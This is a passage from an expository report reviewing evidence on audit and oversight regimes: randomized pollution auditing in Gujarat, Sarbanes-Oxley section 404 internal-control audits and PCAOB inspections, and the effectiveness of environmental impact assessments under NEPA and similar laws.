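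Less controlled studies in other fields support parts of the argument. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who studied hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires and found that higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the Gujarat result, but the two agencies may differ in many ways besides who pays them, a problem that a lottery like the one in Gujarat handles much better.

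### More inspections, chosen by lot

If bad information was the problem, the board could also have inspected plants more often. The same four economists tested this in Gujarat at about the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, an early project summary from their research network, J-PAL, describes a sample of 960 highly polluting plants. The researchers randomly chose 481 to receive enough extra visits to meet the official minimum. Each was assigned at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. These plants were inspected more than twice as often as the other 479. The board's own engineers and scientists made the visits but could not choose which plants got the extra ones.

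In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that the extra visits raised compliance only slightly. They suspected poor targeting, because inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits they chose themselves. When the board decided where to send inspectors, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

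The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the board's freedom to choose which plants to inspect. To separate the two effects, the economists built a mathematical model of how the board picked plants and estimated its main quantities from the experimental data. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That ratio was not observed directly and depends on the model being roughly right, whereas the experiment itself showed that the extra inspections had only a slight effect.

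A lottery worked for auditors but did little for inspections. Assigning auditors by lot keeps plants from picking lenient ones. But when a lottery decides which plants to inspect, the board can't use what its staff already know about who pollutes most. A regulator could sensibly assign auditors by lot and send its own inspectors where it expects trouble.

Duflo and colleagues concluded that the board, despite its inspections, had poor information about plant pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could provide some of that information, since they cover plants that the board rarely visits.

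### Gujarat's later rules

According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the audit experiment, the board's leaders approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. The new rules provided for random assignment, a fee set in advance and re-checks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes random assignment and double-checking as measures the researchers had tested. Both organizations have an interest in showing that their research influenced policy, but the changes they describe are specific.

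The adoption of these rules suggests that a regulator can run such a system outside an experiment. It is less clear whether the audits would stay accurate. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effects might weaken beyond the experiment's two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. In a permanent system, the same people may deal with one another for many years, so the regulator would also need some way to check the back-checkers.

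## Statistical studies of internal-control audits under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not, so researchers have had to use other evidence. They use the size threshold that exempts small companies from part of the work. They also study companies that later admitted their published accounts were wrong, because anyone can check whether the auditor had given a warning.

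### What section 404 requires

Many internal controls are simple. A company might require that the employee who enters a supplier's invoice not also approve the payment, or that someone compare the ledger with the bank statement every month. Section 404(a) covers management's yearly assessment of these procedures, and section 404(b) covers the outside auditor's opinion, for which the auditor has to test the procedures directly.

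The auditor follows a standard written by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that the act created and the SEC oversees. Under the current standard, *AS 2201* (2007), a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct. For example, a company that never checks its ledger against its bank records might have made no mistakes that year, but without that check, mistakes could go unnoticed.

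When a material weakness remains at the end of the fiscal year, management has to disclose it and the auditor has to give an adverse opinion on the controls. Section 404 adds no fine, so its effect depends on how directors, lenders and investors react. The Government Accountability Office's review *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a survey in which investment analysts called a material weakness a "red flag" for deliberate misreporting.

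Nearly all public companies must make the management assessment, but Congress and the SEC have exempted many from having to get the auditor's opinion. The main test is a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Companies with a float below $75 million never had to comply with section 404(b), because the SEC kept postponing the date until Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. In 2012 Congress also exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, provided their annual revenue stays under a cap that is now $1.235 billion. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with a float of up to $700 million and revenue under $100 million. Many biotechnology firms qualify, since investors may value them highly years before they sell anything.

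### From a detailed standard to a risk-based one

The PCAOB deliberately wrote a detailed first standard for internal-control audits, *Auditing Standard No. 2*. Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the board wanted instructions that auditors could not easily evade. In the standard's background notes, the board cited an expert panel's advice that auditors needed "clear, concise and definitive imperatives". The standard required auditors to trace transactions through the company's systems, evaluate how management had assessed the company's controls, and give separate opinions on that assessment and on the controls.

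Most of the investors and auditors who commented on the draft supported this approach. Companies objected that the auditor would repeat tests management had already done, at great expense and for little gain. The board replied that the auditor's work would account for less than half of the cost. Judging by later survey data, the board was only narrowly right. GAO calculated from a 2013 study that auditor fees made up almost half of what companies subject to section 404(b) spent on complying with section 404.

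Critics also called the audits mechanical because auditors started from individual controls and worked upward, testing many whose failure could never have caused a serious error. Suppose a manufacturer has petty cash boxes in forty offices and a sales department under pressure to meet its annual target. An auditor working from a list of controls might check petty cash approvals in all forty offices and have little time left to look for the real danger, which is that someone records January's sales in December.

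In 2007 the board replaced this standard with the one now called AS 2201. The auditor starts from the financial statements, asks "what could go wrong?" in each important account, and then tests the controls that guard against it. The auditor does not have to test a control whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement. The auditor now gives an opinion on the controls but no longer on management's assessment of them. In its *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), the SEC told managers that they did not have to identify every control either, and it deliberately gave them no checklist.

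The definition of a material weakness changed less in meaning than in wording between 2004 and 2007. The 2004 text set the threshold at "more than a remote likelihood" of missing a material misstatement, and the 2007 text set it at a "reasonable possibility". But the 2004 text borrowed an accounting rule under which "more than remote" already meant either reasonably possible or probable, according to the SEC's 2004 notice. The main change was in where auditors look for a weakness.

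A standard that relies on judgment should produce less paperwork, and the nursing-home research gives some reason to prefer it. But relying on judgment also gives an auditor who wants to keep a client more room to decide that a troublesome area is low risk.

### Restatements as a late check on the auditor

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Researchers can use it to check an earlier control audit. If a company admits in 2008 that weak controls made its 2006 accounts wrong, a researcher can look up the 2006 control report and see what management and the auditor told investors.

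Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied restating companies whose errors they could link to control weaknesses. Only 32.4 percent of these companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The others had reported effective controls, and their auditors had agreed. The share that had reported a weakness also declined over time. Companies in general were reporting fewer material weaknesses in those years, but Rice and Weber cautioned that this might not reflect better controls.

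The researchers also compared companies that had reported their weaknesses with those that had not. Companies were less likely to report if they needed to raise outside money or paid their auditor larger fees for non-audit work. We would expect both patterns if managers and auditors had something to lose from an adverse report. Companies that had recently changed managers or auditors were more likely to report, perhaps because newcomers did not have to admit to an earlier mistake of their own. Reporting was also more common where the auditor had put in more effort, so some weaknesses may have gone unreported because the auditor did not look hard enough. These are correlations, and larger companies or those with more complicated accounts may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

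More recent research suggests that auditors have not become much better at warning early. The GAO report describes a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. Auditors had given 34 percent of them an adverse opinion on controls during the misstated period or the year before. The other 66 percent had received a favorable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. GAO separately read 100 restatement filings from 2022 and 2023 and found that management cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. The samples differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but companies evidently recognize a weakness much more easily once they have to explain an error.

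Restatements have a serious flaw as a test, because an error that nobody discovers never becomes a restatement. The sample also misses successes, in which an auditor reports a weakness and the company repairs it before anything goes wrong, though this problem gets less attention. The following invented figures show how much this could matter. In both cases, 100 companies have a material weakness.

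| | Good auditors | Poor auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses reported in time | 60 | 15 |
| Of these, companies that later restate | 10 | 10 |
| Weaknesses not reported | 40 | 85 |
| Of these, companies that later restate | 20 | 20 |
| Share of restating companies that had given a warning | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

With good auditors, most of the companies that reported a weakness fixed it before it caused a material error. With poor auditors, most of the companies with unreported weaknesses had errors that never came to light. The good auditors caught 60 percent of weaknesses and the poor ones 15 percent, but a researcher who studies only restatements would see a warning rate of 33 percent in both cases. So Rice and Weber's figure is good evidence about companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, but it does not measure the share of all weaknesses that auditors find. They acknowledged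 that it was unclear whether their results apply to weaknesses that do not lead to restatements.

Hindsight may also explain some of these cases, since auditors promise only reasonable assurance, and a control that looked adequate in 2006 may look hopeless after someone has found a way around it. But it is hard to believe that hindsight explains two-thirds of them, particularly when the companies that did not report weaknesses had more reason to hide them.

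An adverse opinion gives investors some information, but a favorable opinion is much less reassuring than it sounds. In a 2017 study that GAO cites, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds, or 28 percent. Companies with such reports were more likely to have a fraud come to light within three years. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, found in 2024 that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements in general. The findings are compatible because many restatements correct honest mistakes and few involve fraud.

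### Penalties for the companies that spoke up

In a 2015 article, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Sarah Rice, David Weber and Biyu Wu tested whether companies that hide a weakness suffer for it when the truth comes out. According to Global Compliance News, they examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004, when the section 404 requirements took effect, and the end of 2010. Of these, 134, or about 20 percent, had reported material weaknesses before they announced the restatement, compared with 32.4 percent in the earlier study, which was limited to companies whose errors its researchers could link to weak controls.

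The researchers found no evidence that companies were penalized for failing to report weaknesses. Companies that restated their accounts were more likely to face penalties if they had disclosed weaknesses beforehand. This result was clearest for private lawsuits and for the departure of managers and auditors, and weaker for SEC sanctions. The American Accounting Association, which published the article, pointed out that the result held even for misstatements that appeared intentional.

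The researchers' explanation is that a company that has disclosed a weakness cannot easily claim later that it did not know about it, while one that reported effective controls can say that nobody expected the error. These companies and their auditors had a reason to prefer a clean report, like the developer in the earlier example that faced a penalty for releasing a flagged model.

The result shows that the law provided little deterrent against a false clean report. It doesn't prove that honesty was a bad policy overall, because companies that disclosed weaknesses may have had worse problems, and courts and directors may have been reacting to those. The sample also leaves out every company that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate. The researchers argued that federal law already forbids misleading statements about material facts, including in control reports. Enforcing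 it would be difficult, because judging controls involves so much discretion that a manager can nearly always claim an honest mistake.

### Did the audits improve controls?

Early warning was only one of Congress's goals. An audit that fails to warn investors could still lead a company to repair its controls, and researchers need a different comparison to detect that effect.

Peter Iliev used the $75 million threshold in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*. In the first years, section 404 applied in full to companies above the line and did not yet apply at all to those below it. Companies just above the line are much like companies just below it, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the law than a difference between large and small companies is. Because a company might hold down its float to escape the rule, Iliev used each company's float from before the threshold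 mattered for section 404.

He found that compliance made audits considerably more expensive and earnings reports more conservative, meaning that managers did less to inflate their reported profits. On balance, compliance lowered the market value of the small companies affected. This is probably the best evidence that section 404 changed conduct, but it comes from companies near the threshold during the period of the detailed first standard, and is weak evidence about large companies. The study also cannot separate the effects of the auditor's work from those of management's, since both requirements took effect together.

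In a 2016 article in *The Accounting Review*, Joseph Schroeder and Marcy Shepardson tried to separate the effects of management's assessment of controls from those of the auditor's opinion. They could compare the two because small companies had to begin making management assessments in 2007 but never needed an auditor's opinion. The researchers judged the quality of controls partly from unaudited quarterly figures, because an auditor can correct an error in the annual accounts without the company's controls improving. They found an improvement after auditors began testing controls, but no comparable improvement where only management assessed them. If that is right, the outside audit added something that self-assessment did not, despite the poor record of early warnings. However, researchers cannot observe the quality of controls directly, and any measure based on accounting figures also reflects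 changes in the business.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that the losses from exempting small companies from internal-control audits were larger than the savings. Exempt companies save on audit fees, but some wrongly report that their controls are effective. Their weaknesses then go unrepaired and earnings suffer, while the share price stays too high until investors find out.

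Their conclusion supports the audit requirement, but it depends on estimating which companies misreported, because the misreporting is hidden. The two kinds of loss are also quite different. Lower earnings make a company's owners poorer, while a delayed fall in the share price mostly moves money from people who bought before the fall to those who sold to them. That is unfair to the buyers, but it is not a cost to society in the same sense as a wasted audit fee.

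Restatement rates alone cannot show whether control audits work, because a low rate can mean that few errors were made or that few were found. According to SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, reproduced by GAO, an average of 2.5 percent of the smallest exempt companies made material restatements each year, compared with 2.7 percent of medium-sized companies, whose auditors tested controls. The rate was 1.5 percent for the largest companies and 4 percent for newly listed companies, which are exempt. The similar rates for small and medium-sized companies could mean that control audits have no effect, or that they prevent some errors and uncover others that would have stayed hidden at an exempt company.

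Cindy Alexander and colleagues reported in 2013 on a large survey of company insiders. Most respondents recognized benefits from complying with section 404, but on average they did not think the benefits outweighed the costs, and those at smaller companies were the least satisfied. GAO cites a 2023 survey of 14 biotechnology executives, who thought the auditor's opinion had improved internal controls and the audit committee's confidence in them. They saw less benefit for detecting fraud or raising capital. Executives have reason to exaggerate the cost of rules they dislike, which makes their acknowledgment of benefits somewhat more credible, although people who have spent years building a control system are likely to believe that it works.

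### What the audits cost

Auditors normally charge one fee for auditing both the accounts and the controls, so their bills don't show the cost of section 404(b) separately. GAO instead examined audit fees at companies that outgrew their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Those fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year the requirement began to apply, and by another $47,000 the year after. GAO does not regard its sample of about 100 companies as representative.

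Audit fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 in the year before the requirement applied. Audit committee members and others told GAO that companies sometimes pay to have their controls examined early because they expect to lose the exemption. The timing of the increase is evidence that companies prepared for the audit, but it doesn't show that their controls improved.

The costs weigh more on small companies. At a House hearing in June 2025, the chief executive of Arcutis, which develops skin treatments, said it had spent $11 million on section 404(b), according to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*. Lawrence Cunningham, a corporate governance scholar at the University of Delaware, told the same hearing that "compliance is not the same as accuracy". He said a company can have strong controls and still misreport, and that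 the law treats controls as if they were the goal. He was in effect accusing the law of means-ends decoupling. That risk is real, but the criticism overstates what has happened, because Iliev found that the numbers companies reported had changed along with their procedures.

On this evidence, Section 404 probably improved controls and led companies to report earnings somewhat more honestly, though the cost was high for small companies. It gave poor early warning, because most companies whose accounts later proved wrong had first published a clean control report. Both results are possible if audits work mainly by making companies prepare for them. A finance director who knows that the auditor will test the monthly bank comparison has a reason to make sure someone does it. But when the auditor finds a problem that the company hasn't fixed, both the auditor and the company have reasons to call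 it something less than a material weakness. The audit can therefore improve controls even though its published opinion gives investors only weak evidence that those controls are sound.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB writes the standard and also inspects audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. The most widely used measure from these inspections is the "Part I.A" deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both.

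The latest results, published in August 2026, cover inspections from 2025. The figures below are from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
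| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The inspectors looked at 64 audits at each of the four largest firms and fewer than 30 at each of the other two. The PCAOB put the rate for all the firms it inspected, including small ones, at 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024.

These rates do not measure how common deficiencies are across all audits, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk and only some at random. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are misstated or that it has an undisclosed material weakness, as the PCAOB warned in its 2026 inspection report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) counted only one restatement connected with the 312 audits inspected at these six firms, although an error may take years to surface.

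A PCAOB inspector mainly reads the auditor's file and questions the audit team and, unlike the back-checkers in Gujarat, does not normally recount the stock. This is a reasonable way to catch an auditor who has skipped the work, but it also rewards an auditor for producing a better file. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls at one company had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to it had changed. Auditors may be doing more than inspectors ask because they fear a bad inspection.

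The firms credit their own efforts for the sharp improvement in 2025, and EY points to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, raises the possibility that the inspectors became more lenient. It puts the odds of the four firms' improvement arising by chance at 1 in 14,000, and notes that the rate would have fallen to between 14 and 17 percent if the earlier trend had continued. The calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved, inspections became more lenient, or inspectors chose audits differently.

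The suspicion rests mainly on what was happening to the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. Audit firms can challenge a draft report before the board, and can ask the SEC to review the final one before publication. The board dated its reports on the four largest firms up to nine weeks apart, though a year earlier all four had the same date. The post suggests that some firms got findings removed but acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps such challenges secret. Firms do use the SEC route. In a notice about other inspection reports, the PCAOB (2026) announced that it had updated one because of an SEC decision.

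Data from more years give reason to be careful about both explanations. The rate for the four largest firms rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Audit quality may have fallen that much in two years and then recovered, but it seems more likely that part of the swing came from changes in what inspectors looked at and how strictly they judged it.

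The PCAOB is considering a different way of choosing and planning its inspections, informed by each firm's own quality-control system, according to materials it released in August 2026. This could direct inspectors to the firms and audits that most need inspection. But if it led them to examine fewer actual audits, it would move the PCAOB toward what Power called the control of control. Inspectors would be checking an auditor's system for checking its own work, and that work is itself a check on a company's controls over its accounts.

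### The proposal to exempt more companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit the auditor's opinion on controls to companies that have a public float of at least $2 billion and have filed public reports for at least five years. The proposal would exempt about 1,596 more companies, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* (2026). The newly exempt companies make up 26.7 percent of all SEC filers, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Only about 19 percent of filers would still need the opinion, so more than half of the companies now subject to the requirement would become exempt. The companies below the new threshold together account for about 6.5 percent of the total public float.

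The SEC has not yet adopted the proposal but could do so in the first half of 2027. In *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the SEC stressed the cost of the auditor's opinion but acknowledged that the opinion makes management's report more reliable and can reveal a material weakness that managers had missed or played down. Under the proposal, management would still have to assess its controls under section 404(a), but Schroeder and Shepardson's results suggest that this requirement is less effective than the audit requirement.

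Some supporters of the proposal cite research on earlier exemptions for companies with low revenue. Those companies issued more shares and invested more after they became exempt, with no detectable decline in the quality of their reporting. This is a serious challenge to the estimates by Ge, Koester and McVay, though a decline in reporting is harder to detect once auditors stop testing controls. The researchers cautioned against extending their findings beyond the companies they studied. A biotechnology firm with almost no sales has much simpler accounts than an established manufacturer worth $1.5 billion.

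## Environmental impact assessments compared with the decisions that followed

An environmental impact assessment is supposed to come before a decision, so researchers can compare what the assessors wrote with what the agency or developer then did. They have done this for NEPA and for some of the laws that followed its example in more than 100 countries. The results are fairly consistent. An assessment often changes the details of a project but seldom changes whether it goes ahead. The methods are weaker than in the Gujarat experiment because nobody has assigned impact assessments at random. Most large projects also need an assessment, which leaves few similar projects without one for comparison.

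### From scoping to the record of decision

*How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019) describes the steps that American agencies traditionally followed. An agency announces that it intends to prepare an environmental impact statement, then decides with help from the public which effects to study, a step called scoping. It next writes a draft that describes the project and several alternatives, predicts the effects of each, and explains which one the agency prefers. The public usually has 45 days to comment. The final statement has to respond to the comments, and after about 30 more days the agency issues a record of decision, which gives the chosen alternative, the reasons for it, and any measures to reduce the harm (mitigation).

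NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful alternative. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. Opponents argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for protecting the area's mule deer. The Court held that the agency had to discuss mitigation but did not have to finish a plan or promise to carry one out. It wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." If the Forest Service followed the procedure, it could approve the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

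Other legislatures have required more. *Perspectives on NEPA*, an article in favor of mandatory mitigation, points out that California's law requires public agencies to mitigate or avoid significant effects whenever feasible. Under the federal law, an agency that reads an honest forecast of serious damage and approves the project anyway has met the Court's requirements, even though it has made the same decision it would have made without the forecast.

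### How a vague duty came to bind agencies

NEPA gives agencies "only limited direction" on preparing impact statements, according to a legal guide from the Transportation Research Board. It requires the statement to "accompany" a proposal through the agency's review. The Atomic Energy Commission took this almost literally. Its rules put environmental material in the file for a proposed nuclear plant, but let the licensing board ignore it unless someone raised the issue at the hearing. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court rejected this arrangement, ruling that the board had to weigh the environmental effects itself and that courts would enforce this duty. Judges later called the duty a "hard look", and they could halt a project until the agency had taken one.

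The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created, set the detailed rules in 1978. Every federal agency had to hold a scoping stage, publish a draft for public comment and write a record of decision. The rules also barred agencies from using an impact statement to justify a decision they had already made. An agency could still reject a practicable way of reducing the harm, but it had to explain why in its record of decision, which a judge might read.

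Agencies responded to these demands in different ways, and Allan Wichelman tried to explain why in a 1976 article. Serge Taylor gave a fuller account in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), which examined the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. The agencies needed biologists and other specialists to write their statements. Taylor argued that these employees could change an agency from within if outsiders could challenge its work. An engineer who might otherwise ignore a biologist's warning had to take it seriously if an environmental group could make the same point in court. In *Transformative effectiveness*, Loomis, Bond and Dziedzic also draw from Taylor the condition that an agency needs an internal group committed to the values behind the assessment.

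If Taylor was right, someone who reads only finished impact statements will miss part of NEPA's effect, because a biologist may persuade the engineers to move a dam before anyone starts writing. But we can't know from a study of two agencies how often this happens.

### Planning decisions, public comments and forecasts

In a 1997 study of 40 British planning decisions, Christopher Wood and Carys Jones came close to directly measuring whether environmental assessments changed decisions. In Britain, the developer submits the environmental statement and the local planning authority normally decides whether to grant permission. Wood and Jones read the documents and interviewed planning officers, developers and consultants. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues report the results in *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (2004), a review of research from several countries.

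About 35 percent of the planning officers said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation. Wood and Jones also asked what would have happened without it. The officers thought the decision would have been reversed in only one case (3 percent). In 47 percent of cases they thought the assessment had made no difference to the decision at all. In the other 50 percent they thought the decision would have been the same but the assessment had helped in other ways, such as by providing information for the conditions attached to the permission.

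The contrast between these answers suggests caution about any survey that asks only whether an assessment was "influential". Wood and Jones also found that where people claimed an assessment had mattered, the official reports on the proposals did not reflect that influence. The officers may have been exaggerating, or the reports may have left out part of their reasoning. Asking what would have happened without the assessment is better, but the answers are still guesses. After months of working with an assessment, an officer may find it hard to imagine not knowing what was in it.

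In *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) examined 108 American impact statements spanning 22 years and concluded that public comments led to substantive changes in 62 percent of them. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 cases and credited the public in 69 of those. They changed the mitigation in 45 cases and switched to a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104, and credited the public every time.

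It seems safe to conclude from these figures that agencies often revised their plans after the draft, but less safe to conclude that comments caused nearly all of the revisions, because the agencies themselves supplied the explanations. An agency that moved a road because its budget shrank or a senator complained would have good reason to say it was responding to the public. The percentages are also not fully consistent. The overall rate is slightly lower than the 64 percent that Stava and colleagues give for changes to alternatives alone, and they give 11 percent for switches to a new preferred alternative, although 21 of 104 is 20 percent.

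Ulibarri and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 27 statements for water and energy projects in California. They trained a computer program to sort sentences into seven subjects, including water, habitat and climate change, and used it to compare each project's draft, public comments and final statement. The balance of subjects hardly changed between the draft and the final statement, whatever the comments were about.

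The two studies are more compatible than they seem. An agency could move a power line away from a nesting site and still devote the same share of its final statement to wildlife. The California result is therefore weak evidence that projects stayed the same, but better evidence that comments seldom introduced a subject the agency had neglected. The researchers expected plenty of public comment in California, which has its own demanding assessment law, so it is somewhat surprising that the balance of subjects in the statements did not shift.

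An assessment can also fail because its predictions are vague. In a 1987 book, Paul Culhane and colleagues compared the forecasts in American impact statements with what happened after the projects went ahead. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but many were so vague that almost any outcome would have fitted them. A forecast of "some effect" on fish, for example, gives an official little reason to choose one design over another.

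### Surveys of the people involved

Most other evidence comes from asking people who take part in assessments. Cashmore and colleagues collected the following results in their 2004 review.

| Study | Evidence | Influence on the decision to approve | Effect on design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobus and Lee (1993), UK | 22 statements, 19 questionnaires, some interviews | 55% "important", none "very important" | 47% minor changes, 11% major changes |
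| Sadler (1996), international | 324 questionnaires | 23% very influential, 46% moderately | 14% very influential, 42% moderately |
| Wood and Jones (1997), UK | 40 planning decisions | 35% substantial or considerable | 68% of projects modified |
| Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta (1997), Netherlands | 100 projects, over 600 telephone interviews | Not measured separately | 52% of projects changed |

The surveys used different questions and scales, so a precise average would mean little. But they all found that assessments change the design of roughly half to two-thirds of projects, and most of the changes appear to be small, based on Kobus and Lee's figures. Cashmore and colleagues describe the usual result as "fine tuning" and conclude that assessment plays a limited role in both approval and design.

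Barry Sadler (1996) used the same international survey to support a more favorable verdict. *Environmental Assessment in a Changing World*, his final report on a three-year international study, called environmental assessment one of the more successful policy innovations of the twentieth century. It cited clear examples of benefits, including unsound proposals that sponsors had withdrawn. Most of the practitioners surveyed thought assessments were at least moderately successful at identifying mitigation measures and giving decision-makers clear information. They were much less positive about how well assessments advised on alternatives and made verifiable predictions.

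The disagreement depends largely on what one expects an assessment to do. In Sadler's survey, 54 percent of respondents said that assessment always or often prevents damage that would otherwise occur, but only 18 percent said that it always or often avoids irreversible changes. These answers suggest that an assessment is more likely to make a quarry less noisy than to save the hillside. The respondents may also have been inclined to favor assessment, since just over half of the 324 questionnaires came from members of the professional association for impact assessment, who may well believe in their work and earn a living from it.

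In a 1994 Dutch government study, researchers used three methods to judge whether ten assessments had been effective, and each method gave a different result. They judged two effective when they looked for effects in project documents, four when they also reconstructed what had happened in each case, and six when they relied on what participants believed. Ten cases are too few to support a general percentage. The true number may lie between two and six, because project documents probably omit some real effects and participants probably report some that didn't occur.

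Loomis and Dziedzic (2018), in *Evaluating EIA systems' effectiveness*, reviewed 64 studies published over 20 years and found that researchers still relied heavily on interviews and opinion surveys. They identified the lack of better ways to measure the direct effect of assessments on decisions as one of the field's serious gaps.

### Assessment after the main choice

Suppose a company wants to open a quarry. It finds suitable stone, buys an option on the land, raises money and draws up a plan. Then it hires consultants to assess the environmental effects. The consultants can recommend shorter working hours or trees to hide the machinery, and the company may accept both. But they are unlikely to persuade it to abandon the quarry, and they can't easily suggest another valley where it has no rights to the land.

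This timing problem would explain why assessments lead to many small changes and few large ones. The company has already made its most important choice, and acting on an unwelcome result costs more the later the assessment begins. Sadler listed early timing among four conditions for an effective assessment, because reviewers need to see a proposal while reasonable alternatives are still available. In his survey, respondents also rated assessment as having less influence on a project's location than on its redesign.

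An assessment can also come too early. The 2004 review cites research by Frost, who found that in half of the cases he studied, developers changed their designs after publishing the assessment. The project the consultants had described was not quite the one the developer built, and some of their recommended mitigation may no longer have applied. Cashmore and colleagues blamed the practice of handing the decision-maker a separate report, when both the design and the decision develop over months or years.

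In a 2002 survey by Gwilliam of 58 planning officers in England and Wales, 28 percent said that assessments had a large influence on decisions, but 67 percent thought they should, which suggests that hostility from officials is not the main obstacle. Better reports might help, although their quality is hard to judge. Kobus and Lee found that officers considered 70 percent of the statements satisfactory, while fewer than a quarter passed a standard academic checklist. The officers also asked for more information in about 70 percent of cases, apparently whether or not they were satisfied. This suggests that officials can find a statement satisfactory even when it lacks information they need.

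One response, called strategic environmental assessment, is to assess policies and regional plans before anyone proposes a particular quarry. Sadler thought this was promising, but it was still at an early stage when he wrote.

### Changes made before or instead of a full statement

Studies that compare a published statement with the finished project are poorly suited to finding changes that developers made before publication. Wood and Jones found that developers modified 31 percent of projects only before publishing the statement, 16 percent only afterward, and apparently 21 percent at both stages. A researcher who compared the published statement with the approved project would therefore find changes in 37 percent of cases, although developers had modified 68 percent. Some of the early changes might have happened without the assessment, since developers revise their plans for many reasons,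 but leaving them all out would be a serious mistake.

American law gives agencies a reason to change projects early, because an agency that can make a finding of no significant impact avoids a full impact statement. Agencies complete only hundreds of full statements a year, compared with tens of thousands of the shorter environmental assessments. When a project would cause too much damage to qualify, the agency can promise enough mitigation to bring the expected damage below the threshold. Lawyers call this a "mitigated" finding, and courts have accepted it.

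Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, argued that the full environmental impact statement works as a "penalty default", a rule so unattractive that people will go to some trouble to avoid it. A highway department that wants to fill ten acres of wetland might agree to fill only two if this saves it years of work. On this view, NEPA can protect the environment most effectively when the agency never writes a full statement. Critics complain that avoiding the statement this way evades the public disclosure Congress wanted. Both can be right, because a promise to fill less wetland may reduce the damage and also keep the public from seeing a full comparison of alternatives.

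The weakness in the argument is that NEPA, as Karkkainen pointed out, does not require follow-up monitoring, so nobody can be sure that the damage stays below the threshold. If the highway department fills six acres instead of two, the file will still contain a finding of no significant impact. Karkkainen proposed that agencies monitor the actual effects and adjust their mitigation as they learn more. His article explains a plausible incentive but does not measure how much damage agencies avoided.

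Agencies can also avoid review without reducing environmental harm, by declaring a whole category of routine actions exempt. Such an exemption is more reasonable for repainting an office than for a timber sale. Moriarty argued in the *New York University Law Review* that these categorical exclusions had steadily broadened and invited abuse by agencies that wanted to escape NEPA's burden. A heavy review requirement can therefore lead an agency either to reduce a project's harm or to reclassify the project, and we would need to examine the project itself to know which it did.

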